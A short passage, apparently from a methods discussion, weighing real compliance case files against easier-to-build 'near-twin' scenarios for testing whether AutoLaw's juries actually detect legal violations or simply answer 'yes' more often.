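This design comes closest to real compliance work but is also the hardest to build, because complaints and investigation files are often confidential and authorities publish few cases in which they found no violation. Near-twins are much easier to produce, since a tester can write one for each scenario in an existing test. Adding them to AutoLaw would show whether its juries detect violations or just return "yes" more often.
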